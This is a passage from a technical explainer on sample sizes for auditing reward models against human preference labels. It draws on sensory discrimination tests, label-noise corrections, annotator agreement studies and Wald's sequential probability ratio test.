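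The disadvantage of the triangle and duo-trio tests grows as the difference gets smaller. Near zero, the chance of a correct answer in a 2-AFC rises by about 0.28 per unit of d′. The curves for the other two tests start out flat. Neither test depends on which recipe is sweeter, so a d′ of 0.1 gives the same result in either direction, and a smooth curve that is symmetrical about zero has no slope there. For small differences, their gain over guessing is about 0.09 × d′². Halving a small difference therefore halves the gain in a 2-AFC but cuts it to about a quarter in the other two. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the gain, so when d′ falls from 1 to 0.5, the number of trials rises about fourfold in the 2-AFC and fourteenfold in the other two.

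As in the triangle test, judges in the tetrad test are not told which quality to compare. Its curve is also flat at a d′ of zero, but it rises faster because the fourth cup gives the judge two examples of each recipe, which makes the groups easier to see. ASTM specifies 82 judges for a d′ of 1 at these risks, slightly more than the 78 in the table, because it uses exact binomial probabilities.

An extra cup can also tire the palate or overload the memory. ASTM recommends tests with fewer samples for products that cause too much fatigue or carry-over. The tetrad test can tolerate some of this. At a d′ of 1, its calculated advantage over the triangle test disappears only if the extra cup raises the noise in the judge's sensations by about 40%. Researchers also disagree about the "specified" tetrad, in which the judge knows which quality to look for. Its theoretical advantage over the 2-AFC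 is slight, and Ennis and Jesionka argued that nobody should use it because tasting more samples adds noise. In a large experiment, *Reconsidering the Specified Tetrad Test* found the specified tetrad significantly more sensitive than the 2-AFC, so the extra noise does not always outweigh the advantage.

### Which test suits a reward model

In an audit of a reward model, people judge which of two responses is better. This is a directional comparison on a named quality, "better", so the 2-AFC is the natural protocol. Triangle tests would require many more judgments and would not show which response people prefer.

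The 28 trials in the table cannot replace the 221 pairs in the running example. All 28 are judgments of the same two products, so they show only that people can tell those products apart. Distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 10% one requires judgments on many different pairs, because the audit measures how the reward model behaves across pairs.

A small d′ can explain label noise, since even careful judges label close pairs unreliably. If everyone would prefer the same response after perceiving both perfectly, the chance that a single label contradicts that preference is 1 − Φ(d′/√2). This gives 36% at a d′ of 0.5, 24% at 1, 8% at 2 and 2% at 3.

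The triangle and duo-trio tests measure only whether people can tell two responses apart. They are useful when a reward model gives very different scores to nearly identical texts. Suppose an editor changes a few words in a response and its score rises by 3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people should prefer the new version 95% of the time. In a Thurstonian model, that preference rate requires a d′ of at least 2.4, and judges who perceive a difference that large should pass about 80% of duo-trio tests. Around 20 tests, each with a different reader, would distinguish that pass rate from guessing, at the usual false-positive and false-negative rates.

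If readers do no better than chance at telling the two versions apart, the reward model is probably reacting to something people don't notice. If they can tell them apart, the score may still be wrong, since people can see a difference without caring about it, or can prefer the old version. The test needs 20 readers per pair, so it is practical for following up a few suspicious cases but too expensive for a whole audit.

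### Where the analogy with tasting breaks down

When judges in a tasting test try to pick out the cup made to a different recipe, the tester knows which cup it is and can mark each answer right or wrong, even if every judge misses it. In a preference test, people's choices define the right answer, and a judge who prefers the less popular response may still have perceived both perfectly well.

Perception and preference are easy to confuse when the questions used to test them differ in logical structure. In early experiments, people tasted two samples of distilled water and one of tap water. They picked out the tap water more consistently when asked which sample they preferred than when asked which was the odd one out, and some researchers concluded that liking is more sensitive than perception. Geelhoed, MacRae and Ennis (1994), in *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity*,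 repeated the experiment with extra conditions. The advantage disappeared in the two conditions where the preference question had the same logical structure as the oddity question. All the results fitted a model in which everyone has the same d′ but 25% of people prefer distilled water.

Suppose 63% of judges prefer response A to response B. Everyone could have the same taste and find the responses hard to tell apart, which works out to a d′ of 0.47. The same 63% would result if the responses were easier to tell apart, with a d′ of 1, and a quarter of people had the opposite taste. An auditor who collects one vote per person cannot distinguish these cases. Showing the same pair to the same people again would help, because people with a settled taste change their answers only through perceptual noise. Repeated judgments are not independent, though, and ASTM's *Standard Practice for Estimating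 Thurstonian Discriminal Distances* (2003) requires a different analysis for them.

Judges can usually taste a food sample again, but their palates tire and some foods change in the meantime, such as cereal in milk. A text stays the same, so careful rereading should remove much of the noise in their judgments. But in a triangle test, where two of the three texts are identical, a patient judge can find the odd one by comparing them word by word, without noticing a difference in quality. A test of what ordinary readers notice would have to hide each text before showing the next, or limit the reading time.

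The auditor also can't get around this by using different responses from the same language model as the "identical" samples. The 2018 duo-trio standard applies only to homogeneous products, and ASTM (2025) considers the same-different test unsuitable for pizza slices and chocolate chip cookies, because variation between servings can cause "false" differences. Answers from one chatbot vary at least as much, so a judge could tell two of them apart for reasons unrelated to which model wrote them.

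Texts can also differ in many ways at once. The formulas above assume a single quality, such as sweetness. Greengard and colleagues derive a duo-trio formula for any number of qualities, which makes it possible to calculate what the extra ones cost. Keep the true difference at a d′ of 1, but let the judge's sensations also vary at random in other qualities that are the same in both recipes:

| Number of qualities in which sensations vary | Correct duo-trio answers | Trials needed |
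|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2% | 311 |
| 2 | 56.7% | 480 |
| 10 | 53.5% | 1,790 |

The judge compares overall distances, so random variation in the irrelevant qualities hides the real difference. A judge in a two-alternative forced-choice (2-AFC) test who attends only to the named quality avoids this problem and still needs 28 trials.

However, "better" is a much vaguer quality than "sweeter". To decide which response is better, a judge has to weigh accuracy against length, tone and layout, and different judges will use different weights. The 2-AFC therefore probably keeps only part of its advantage. An auditor who asks a narrower question, such as which response is more accurate, will probably get more consistent answers, but the resulting error rate will be for accuracy, not overall preference.

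### Forced choice or "no preference"

Judges may not report "no difference" under the tetrad and duo-trio standards. If a judge asks to, the tester tells them to answer at random, and the judge may note in the comments that the answer was a guess. This rule has a good statistical justification, though it sounds unreasonable.

A "no preference" option brings back the threshold that complicates the same-different test. The judge now chooses a response only if it seems better by more than some amount, and judges set that amount differently. Take two judges who both perceive a d′ of 1 between a better response and a worse one. The figures are calculated from the Thurstonian model:

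| | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the better response | 64% | 36% |
| Says "no preference" | 22% | 60% |
| Chooses the worse response | 14% | 4% |
| Correct among the choices made | 82% | 90% |

An auditor who leaves out the ties would conclude that the second judge is more accurate, when that judge is only more cautious. The cautious judge's ties also contain information, because the judge would have picked the better response in 66% of them if required to choose. People who feel that they are guessing often do better than chance.

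Forced choice also has a drawback: it hides pairs in which neither response is better. Compusense's *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation* describes a compromise in the 1998 edition of ASTM's guide to supporting advertising claims. The interviewer asked a forced-choice question but accepted "no preference" from people who said they had none.

For an audit, it seems better to require judges to choose on every pair and let them tick a box when they are guessing. The choices keep the weak information that a "no preference" answer would discard, and ticks from several judges on the same pair suggest a real tie. The auditor should decide in advance how many ticks remove a pair from the population, because a rule chosen afterwards could remove the pairs on which the reward model did badly.

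## Sample sizes when human labels are noisy

In the running example, an auditor with perfect labels needs 221 pairs to tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one. If one label in five is wrong, the same decision takes about 1,749 pairs.

Label noise, η, is the chance that one human label contradicts the reference preference. During the audit, the auditor sees only whether the person and the reward model chose differently. They differ when exactly one of them is wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the reward model alone is wrong with probability ε(1 − η), and the person alone with probability η(1 − ε). Adding the two gives the disagreement rate:

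q = ε(1 − η) + η(1 − ε) = η + ε(1 − 2η)

Suppose the reward model's error rate is 5% and the label noise is 20%. In 100 pairs, on average, the reward model alone is wrong on 4, the person alone on 19 and both on 1. The auditor counts 23 disagreements, but only 4 of them are reward model errors. The auditor also counts the pair that both got wrong as correct, because the reward model and the person agree on it. If the reward model's error rate is 10% instead, it alone is wrong on 8 pairs, the person alone on 18 and both on 2, so the auditor counts 26 disagreements.

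So the auditor now has to tell 23% from 26%. The earlier formula gives

n = ((1.645 × √(0.23 × 0.77) + 1.282 × √(0.26 × 0.74)) / 0.03)² ≈ 1,749

and a pass mark of 431 disagreements. Noise raises the sample in two ways, each of which multiplies it by about 2.8. The gap between the rates shrinks from 5 points to 3, and a rate near 25% varies more from sample to sample than a rate near 5%. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of noise.

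| Label noise | Disagreement rate at 5% error | Disagreement rate at 10% error | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 10% | 221 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 14% | 425 |
| 10% | 14% | 18% | 707 |
| 20% | 23% | 26% | 1,749 |
| 30% | 32% | 34% | about 4,720 |
| 40% | 41% | 42% | about 20,800 |

An audit needs about a quarter as many labels from experts with 5% noise as from ordinary judges with 20%, so experts save money if each of their labels costs less than about four times as much. Expert labels may cost more than that. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) paid expert annotators $250 an hour, while *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) paid survey-platform participants $14 an hour.

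### More pairs or more judges

An auditor can also reduce noise by asking several people about each pair and taking the majority answer. In the running example, each judge has a noise rate η of 20%. If three judges err independently, their majority is wrong with probability 3η²(1 − η) + η³, or 10.4%.

| Judges per pair | Noise in the majority vote | Pairs needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
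| 1 | 20% | 1,749 | 1,749 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 734 | 2,202 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 463 | 2,315 |
| 7 | 3.3% | 350 | 2,450 |

Collecting three votes on every pair reduces the number of pairs needed but increases the total number of labels. This makes sense when pairs are scarce, such as when the auditor has a fixed file of 800. The auditor can also skip the third judge whenever the first two agree, since the third vote can't change the result. Two judges with 20% noise disagree on 32% of pairs, so this takes an average of 2.32 labels per pair, or about 1,700 in all, slightly fewer than with single labels.

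Published simulations support different ways of splitting a labelling budget because they use different measures of performance. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fitted a simulator to five sets of human ratings on topics such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. They simulated one model that answers as the human raters do and another with extra noise, then looked for the smallest number of labels that showed a significant difference between them.

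For accuracy against the majority vote, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets, and 100 worked best on the fifth, which had 12 answer categories. For total variation, which compares the whole distribution of answers, the best number of raters per item ranged from 40 to 240.

Extra raters per item can even make accuracy less useful for telling which of two models is better. In one simulation based on toxicity ratings, Pandita and colleagues divided 2,500 labels between items and raters in different ways. The better model scored higher 86% of the time with 2,500 items and one rater each, but only 56% of the time with 100 items and 25 raters each. A large vote smooths out the worse model's extra noise, so both models tend to get the same majority answer, and scores based on fewer items are less stable.

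*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that more raters helped when the measure was the average size of a model's errors, while more items helped when it was the share of items on which one model came closer to the human average. If one model is off by 0.10 on an item and the other by 0.12, revising the first error to a more precise 0.11 changes that model's average error but not which model is closer.

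An audit that counts wrong rankings also records a yes or no for each pair, so it should usually spend its budget on more pairs rather than more raters per pair. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, warn that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, but they also recommend more items when the goal is to match the majority vote. Many raters are needed to estimate what share of people prefer an answer, such as to check the reward model's prediction that 69% prefer the wrong answer about February. Measuring that share to within 10 points would take about 80 raters for that one pair.

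None of these simulations directly shows how large an audit should be. They compare two models that each give many answers per item, whereas a reward model gives one fixed ranking. Pandita and colleagues also did not test their results on newly collected labels.

### An error that more pairs cannot remove

To get from the disagreement rate back to the error rate, the auditor has to know the noise:

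ε = (q − η) / (1 − 2η)

Suppose the auditor believes that η is 20% but it is really 22%. A reward model with a 5% error rate will produce a disagreement rate of 24.8%, which the formula will convert to an estimated error rate of 8%. The 2-point error in η has shifted the estimate by 3 points. If η is really 23.3%, the same model will appear to have a 10% error rate.

This makes the 1,749-pair plan unreliable. With 22% noise, its false-alarm risk rises from 5% to about 55%. With 18% noise, its miss risk rises from 10% to about 60%. A larger sample doesn't help, because it makes the measured disagreement rate more precise but the auditor still misinterprets that rate. With ten times as many pairs and 22% noise, a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm risk would fail the good model almost every time.

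Less noisy labels reduce the problem. If experts have 7% noise and the auditor assumes 5%, the estimate is off by 2 points instead of 3. With a majority vote of three ordinary judges, the error is 2.3 points when each judge has 22% noise and the auditor assumes 20%. The problem is less serious for someone who only wants to rank two reward models on the same labelled pairs, because independent noise shrinks the difference between their disagreement rates without reversing it.

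### Estimating the noise

The simplest way to estimate η is to have two people label the same pairs. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

A = (1 − η)² + η²

which gives η = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2. An agreement rate of 68% implies 20% noise. This assumes that the two judges are equally noisy, that they err independently and that every pair is equally hard.

If those assumptions hold, an auditor can label every audit pair twice and estimate η and ε from the same data. By a normal approximation, the running example then needs about 925 pairs, or 1,850 labels. That is 6% more labels than the single-label plan, which works only if the auditor already knows η. The increase is small because the sampling errors partly cancel. If the judges happen to make more mistakes than usual, they disagree more with each other as well as with the reward model, so the correction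 also grows.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking the same person to judge a comparison twice to check whether they are paying attention, because a careful person should repeat most choices even when the public is divided. But if the reference preference is the majority view, someone who consistently holds a minority view will contradict it both times. Self-agreement therefore tends to understate the noise in this case, and understates it further when people remember their first answer.

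A second method is expert adjudication, in which an expert rechecks a random sample of labels. The share that the expert overturns estimates η if the expert's choice is the reference preference. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many checks it would take to tell an annotator who is always careful from one who sometimes guesses. On three datasets where most preferences were vague, it took 100 to 500 checks, even on the optimistic assumption that the checker knew how the population was split on each pair. They point out that a company that could pay for that many checks could hire the experts to label the data instead.

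The same objection applies to an audit. Estimating a 20% noise rate to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,540 adjudicated labels, while the whole audit would take only 221 labels from an expert who is always right. Adjudicating a random sample is therefore worthwhile mainly if the auditor can reuse the estimate, for example to audit several reward models with the same judges and the same kind of pairs.

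Sending the expert only the pairs on which the judge and the reward model disagree is cheaper, provided the expert isn't told which choice came from the reward model. With 20% label noise, an infallible expert would confirm reward model errors on 4% of all pairs for the good model and 8% for the bad one. Telling these rates apart takes about 281 ordinary labels and about 70 expert checks. If the expert has 5% noise, it takes about 356 labels and 80 to 95 checks. With an infallible expert, the result is also much less sensitive to the assumed label noise η, and an error of 2 percentage points in η changes the estimated error rate by only about 0.1 points. However, the expert never sees pairs on which the judge and the reward model made the same mistake.

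The third method is to mix in items with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that the answers to such items should be certain and that the items should look like the rest of the task. They selected the pairs on which a reward model was most confident and tested them with 90 annotators. Performance on these pairs distinguished accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better than explicit instructions such as "Please select the first option".

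These items are good at catching people who click at random, but they give too low an estimate of η for an audit because they are easy pairs with certain answers, while ordinary pairs include close calls. Using a reward model to select them is also circular if the auditor is checking that model or a closely related one.

### What published agreement rates imply

Agreement figures in recent preference datasets range from about 60% to 85%, but they don't all measure the same thing.

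In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared two responses to each of their own past chatbot queries, one written with access to their personal history and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same comparisons again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 (68%). None of the original 75 judgments was a tie, so a change to "about the same" also counted as disagreement.

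*LegalRewardBench* (2026) has 1,331 pairs of legal answers. In a double-blind check of about 67 of them (5%), people agreed about 80% of the time. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 90%, which implies noise of 5% to 18%. Over that range of noise, the running example would need between about 440 and 1,500 pairs.

In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three PhD-level annotators to rank sets of two to four long research reports. The annotators agreed 63% of the time before discussing their differences and about 85% afterward, and the researchers discarded the cases that remained unresolved. The 85% figure can't be used to estimate noise because the annotators' judgments were no longer independent after discussion.

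Better instructions can also raise agreement. Yasunaga and colleagues had three annotators judge each answer to a question about an image. After pilot rounds, they told annotators to focus on major errors and omissions. Unanimous agreement on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%, and the rate of "non-disagreement" on comparisons between two answers rose from 63% to 75%.

The table converts some of these figures into noise. For three judges, the chance of a unanimous answer is 1 − 3η(1 − η).

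| Source | Reported agreement | Noise under the simple model |
|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 68%, same person twice | 20% |
| *LegalRewardBench* | about 80%, between people | 11% |
| Yasunaga and colleagues, correctness | 61% unanimous, then 75% | 15%, then 9% |
| *DeepResearch RewardBench*, before discussion | 63% | 25% if between two annotators, 14% if unanimous |

The last row treats every ranking as a choice between two reports, which is only partly true. If a page of instructions improved an audit's preference labels as much as it improved the correctness labels of Yasunaga and colleagues, the sample in the running example would fall from about 1,150 pairs to about 650.

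Some studies report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. When judges choose each response about equally often, kappa equals 2A − 1, so a kappa of 0.68 means 84% agreement. When one answer dominates, kappa can be low even though agreement is high. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items in a quality check and another accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the items but had a kappa of 0. An auditor should therefore ask for the raw counts.

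### Where the simple model fails

Real ties are one reason not to take the conversion literally. An agreement rate of 68% could mean that judges pick the worse response 20% of the time on every pair, or that they are always right on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64% because neither response is better. In the first case, the auditor needs 1,749 pairs. In the second, the auditor could remove the ties and would need only 221 of the remaining pairs.

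There is some evidence that ties matter this much. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, the five annotators called a tie on 23% of items, and they disagreed mostly about ties. When two annotators both picked a side, their average kappa was 0.68, which implies about 9% noise. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected expert judgments of aesthetics. Its annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus.

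Labels also tend to be noisier on close pairs, as the d′ model predicts. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 73.9% of their 46 strong preferences and 58.6% of their 29 slight ones. With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance.

Suppose half the pairs are clear, with 5% label noise, and half are close, with 35%. The average noise is 20%, but two judges agree on 72.5% of pairs, from which the simple formula estimates the noise at 16.5%. If the reward model errs on 5% of both kinds of pair, the auditor will estimate its error rate at 9.7% and probably fail a good model. If it instead errs on 9% of close pairs and 1% of clear ones, the estimate is 8%. Majority voting also helps less than it would if every pair had 20% noise. Three judges reduce the average noise to 14.5% rather than 10.4%, because their votes are still unreliable on the close pairs.

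Label noise is most harmful when judges make the same errors. In the February example, a heading, bullet points and a confident tone could mislead several judges at once. Suppose such features mislead every judge on 10% of pairs, and independent mistakes on the rest bring the average noise to 20%. Any two judges will agree on 82% of pairs, so an auditor who assumes all mistakes are independent will estimate the noise at 10%. Adding votes can't bring the actual noise below 10%.

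Judges and the reward model can also share errors, which seems likely when the model learned from similar people's choices. For example, a bad model might have a 10% error rate and the judges 20% noise. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 2% of pairs. If both are wrong on 5% instead, the disagreement rate falls from 26% to 20%, and the formula estimates an error rate of zero. The auditor would then pass the bad model with more confidence than a good one. Labelling every pair twice doesn't reveal the problem, and using an AI judge for the second label could make it worse. The best defence is probably to have experts check some pairs where the judge and the reward model agree.

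### Judges who label many pairs

The calculations so far have treated the 1,749 labels as independent. In practice, a few dozen people might supply them, and a careless person will be careless on many pairs. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations do not account for this dependence.

The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of pairs each judge labels, and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same judge, where a result is whether the label disagrees with the reward model. If each judge labels 35 pairs and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 34 × 0.05 = 2.7, so the auditor needs about 4,720 labels instead of 1,749. If each judge labels 10 pairs, the design effect is 1.45 and the auditor needs about 2,540.

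Collecting more labels from the same judges soon stops helping, because J judges can't supply more than the equivalent of J/ρ independent labels, however many pairs they label. If ρ is 0.05, ten judges supply the equivalent of at most 200 independent labels, and an audit that needs 1,749 requires at least 88 judges. If ρ is 0.01, 18 judges could be enough, though each would have to label many pairs.

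The beta-binomial model describes where this correlation comes from. Each judge has a personal disagreement rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The chance that a judge disagrees with the reward model on k of m pairs is then

P(k) = C(m, k) × B(k + a, m − k + b) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function. The average disagreement rate is a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). For an average of 23% and a ρ of 0.05, a is 4.37 and b is 14.63. Judges' personal rates then have a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so one judge at 14% and another at 32% would be unremarkable. A judge with 35 pairs would disagree with the reward model on 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.1. If all judges were alike, it would be 2.5.

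An auditor can fit a and b to the counts from a pilot. The pilot needs a reasonable number of judges because each one contributes a single personal rate. Labelling every pair twice, with judges paired at random, also removes much of the problem, because the correction then uses the noise of the people who did the audit. The model assumes that each judge's noise stays constant during a session, but fatigue could change it.

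The same formula applies to pairs that share a prompt. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* used 20 prompts with six pairs each. If results within a prompt had a correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 2, and the 120 pairs would provide as much information as 60 independent ones. The study accounted for this by calculating its standard errors from whole prompts rather than individual pairs.

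### Labels that express no stable preference

All these methods assume that a right answer exists and that people sometimes miss it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't express a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion about. People also form preferences on the spot, so wording or context can change their answers.

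Their evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. In one, the same person's scores for very similar exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the other, which concerned harmful requests, 16.7% of ratings on prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points.

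Less consistent annotators rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so the inconsistency was not symmetric noise. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain why people answered inconsistently, because the inconsistencies remained among annotators who passed attention checks. They accept that a better statistical model could account for the noise in some labels. For example, if someone chooses A over B three times out of four, a model can represent that as a weak preference. But they say this doesn't help when no preference exists or when answers depend on the wording.

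The argument is weaker for a reward model audit than for surveys of values. Scores out of 100 can drift more than a choice between two responses, and Ghafouri and colleagues concede that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. The argument is stronger when the choice depends on tone, harm or politics. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to collect preference data, also concludes that some preferences are ill-defined or not universal, even under a structured protocol.

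An auditor can estimate how often judges repeat their choices, to within about 9 percentage points, by asking them about 100 of the pairs again a few days later. If judges repeat few of their choices on some type of pair, the auditor should report that those pairs have no usable reference preference, because a more precise error rate for them would mean little.

The auditor shouldn't drop every pair on which a judge changed sides, because this removes close pairs more often than clear ones, and reward models probably make more of their errors on close pairs. In the earlier example with half clear and half close pairs, a reward model that errs on 2% of the clear pairs and 18% of the close pairs has an overall error rate of 10%. After the auditor drops the pairs with changed answers, the error rate on the remaining pairs is 8%. Dropping inconsistent judges can also shift the result, as it did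 for the harm ratings, so the auditor should set any rule for dropping judges in advance, like the rule for ties.

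## Stopping early with sequential tests

Under the fixed plan for the running example, the auditor checks 233 pairs and fails a reward model that makes 18 or more errors. If the eighteenth error comes on pair 150, the other 83 pairs cannot change the verdict, so the auditor can stop. A model with a 10% error rate makes its eighteenth error after just under 180 pairs on average, so stopping there saves about a quarter of the labels. The auditor saves almost nothing on good models, because a model is certain to pass only after 216 correct rankings, which takes about 227 pairs at a 5% error rate. To save more, the auditor has to stop while the verdict could still change, which affects both the risk of failing a good model and the risk of passing a bad one.

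### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A test at the 5% significance level has a 5% false-alarm risk if the auditor runs it once. An auditor who runs it after every batch of labels, and stops at the first significant result, gives an unlucky streak several chances to fail a good model. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the risk for a trial of two equally good treatments, with equally spaced looks at the data:

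| Number of looks | False-alarm risk if each look uses the 5% level | Level per look that keeps the overall risk at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The risk of a false alarm keeps rising with repeated looks at the data. It is 37% after 100 looks and 53% after 1,000, and someone who never stops looking will eventually get a false alarm. The risk would be higher if every look used fresh data instead of reusing the earlier data. Five looks would then give a risk of 23%, and ten would give 40%.

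The simplest remedy is to test at the corrected significance level in the last column. Pocock did this for a lymphoma trial with five planned analyses. The final analysis was significant at the 5% level but not at the corrected level of 1.58%, so he called the apparent advantage of one drug combination interesting but inconclusive. The auditor has to fix the number of looks in advance, because the corrected level depends on it.

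Repeated checking also raises the risk of false claims on AI leaderboards. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions. Two standard ranking methods with a nominal 5% risk produced a false claim in under 4% of runs when results were checked once, but in 30% and 51% of runs when they were checked 200 times.

Repeated checks also make it easier for a bad model to pass. An auditor can rule out a 10% error rate with 95% confidence by finding no errors in 29 pairs, at most one in 46, two in 61, three in 76 or four in 89. Each check alone has at most a 5% chance of passing a model with a 10% error rate. But an auditor who runs the checks in order and stops at the first pass has an 11.5% chance of passing that model (calculated from the binomial distribution).

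### Wald's test

A sequential test checks the evidence as labels arrive and can stop early under a rule fixed in advance. The method comes from weapons factories. In *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop*, Armitage (2013) recalls his wartime work on inspecting products such as fuses. An inspector might test 30 from a large batch, but it was cheaper to test a small sample first and add more only if the result was unclear. Abraham Wald developed the general theory and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

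Wald's test, the sequential probability ratio test, compares two possible disagreement rates: q₀ for an acceptable reward model and q₁ for an unacceptable one. After n pairs with d disagreements, the likelihood ratio is

LR = (q₁/q₀)^d × ((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))^(n − d)

LR is the probability of the labels at q₁ divided by their probability at q₀. The auditor fails the model if LR reaches an upper boundary B, passes it if LR falls to a lower boundary A, and otherwise checks another pair.

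The boundaries follow from the two risks. Every sequence of labels that ends in a fail is at least B times as probable at q₁ as at q₀. Adding up all such sequences, the chance of failing a bad model is at least B times the chance of failing a good one, so 1 − β ≥ Bα. The same reasoning for passes gives β ≤ A(1 − α). Wald treated both as equalities:

B = (1 − β)/α = 0.90/0.05 = 18

A = β/(1 − α) = 0.10/0.95 = 0.105

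They would be exact if LR always landed on a boundary, but it usually jumps slightly past it. The proof in *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, also shows that however far LR jumps, the false-alarm risk is at most 1/B, or 5.6%, and the miss risk is at most A, or 10.5%.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with risks as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average, at either of the two rates. A test with risks this low therefore can't reduce the average number of labels needed for good models, even by using more labels on bad ones.

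### Two trainees on a tasting panel

Taking logarithms turns the two boundaries into parallel straight lines on a chart, so a tester can run Wald's test by hand. The international standard ISO 16820, *Sensory analysis* (2019), uses this method for forced-choice tasting tests. In its first example, two trainees take a series of triangle tests, with breaks long enough to avoid fatigue.

A trainee who only guesses succeeds in 1/3 of the trials. The analyst wants people who truly detect the difference in half of them, which lucky guesses raise to a success rate of 2/3. The analyst accepts a 5% risk of admitting a guesser and a 10% risk of rejecting someone at the target. After n trials, the lines are

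reject: −1.624 + 0.5n correct answers

accept: 2.085 + 0.5n correct answers

Trainee A gets every trial right. After four trials, A's four correct answers are just below the upper line, which is at 4.085. After five trials, the line is at 4.585 and A's five correct answers are above it, so the analyst accepts A. Trainee B gets only the second and third trials right. After seven trials, B's two correct answers are still above the lower line, which is at 1.876. After eight trials, the line is at 2.376 and B's two correct answers are below it, so the analyst rejects B.

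Each correct answer doubles LR and each wrong one halves it. Trainee A's ratio goes from 16 to 32, passing the boundary of 18, and Trainee B's goes from 1/8 to 1/16, passing the boundary of 0.105. Since LR can only be a power of two, the test actually stops at 32 or 1/16. Exact formulas for this case in the MIT notes give risks of 2.9% and 6.1%, rather than the planned 5% and 10%. The test takes an average of about 11 trials for a guesser and 13 for someone at the target, compared with about 18 for a fixed-length test.

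ISO also suggests lowering the required detection rate to 40% to reduce the number of trials. This seems to be a mistake, because it brings the two success rates closer together, at 1/3 and 0.6, and by Wald's approximation raises the average number of trials by more than half.

An auditor could screen human judges in the same way, using pairs with known answers. Distinguishing a judge who guesses from one with 20% label noise would take around a dozen pairs on average.

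### What Wald's test saves in an audit

With perfect labels, the disagreement rates in the running example are 5% and 10%. Each error doubles LR, and each correct ranking multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or 0.947. The lines are

pass: −3.01 + 0.0724n errors

fail: 3.87 + 0.0724n errors

A reward model can pass after 42 pairs at the earliest, if it makes no errors. It can fail after as few as five errors, if all five come within the first 15 pairs.

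The average sample size is the average final value of ln(LR) divided by its average change per pair. For a good model, ln(LR) finishes near ln(0.105) = −2.251 in 95% of audits and near ln(18) = 2.890 in the other 5%, for an average of −1.994. Its average change per pair is 0.05 × 0.693 − 0.95 × 0.0541 = −0.0167, so the average sample size is 119 pairs. The table gives the same calculation for the bad model and for noisy labels, along with the largest average sample size for any rate in between.

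| | Model with 5% errors | Worst rate in between | Model with 10% errors | Fixed sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 119 | 174 | 115 | 221 |
| 20% label noise | 830 | 1,336 | 963 | 1,749 |

Early stopping therefore saves about half the labels when the model's error rate is one of the two planned rates, and about a fifth to a quarter when it is a little above 7%, where the savings are smallest. The test ends much sooner when the model is clearly good or clearly bad. With perfect labels, a model with a 2% error rate passes after about 58 pairs on average, and one with a 20% error rate fails after just over 30.

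These averages are slightly too low because they were calculated as if the test stopped exactly at the boundary. A single error adds 0.693 to ln(LR), so failing models usually finish well above it. Correcting for this raises the averages with perfect labels to about 125 pairs at both rates and lowers the false-alarm risk to about 4%. With noisy labels each step is smaller, so the correction hardly matters.

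Wald's test is no more robust to a wrong estimate of label noise than a fixed plan. If the noise is 22% and the auditor assumes 20%, the test fails a good model about 57% of the time, compared with about 55% for the fixed plan.

A sequential test also depends more on the order of the labels. If three people supply the first 100 labels, their habits could decide the result before anyone else has judged a pair. The auditor should put the pairs in random order and spread the judges evenly from the start. When many people work at once, some labels will arrive after the test has stopped. Pocock warns that late results in a trial can contradict the decision already made, so the auditor should decide in advance whether to count late labels. Pocock also advises some secrecy about interim results, because seeing them can change how the people running a trial behave. For the same reason, the judges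 in an audit should not see the running count.

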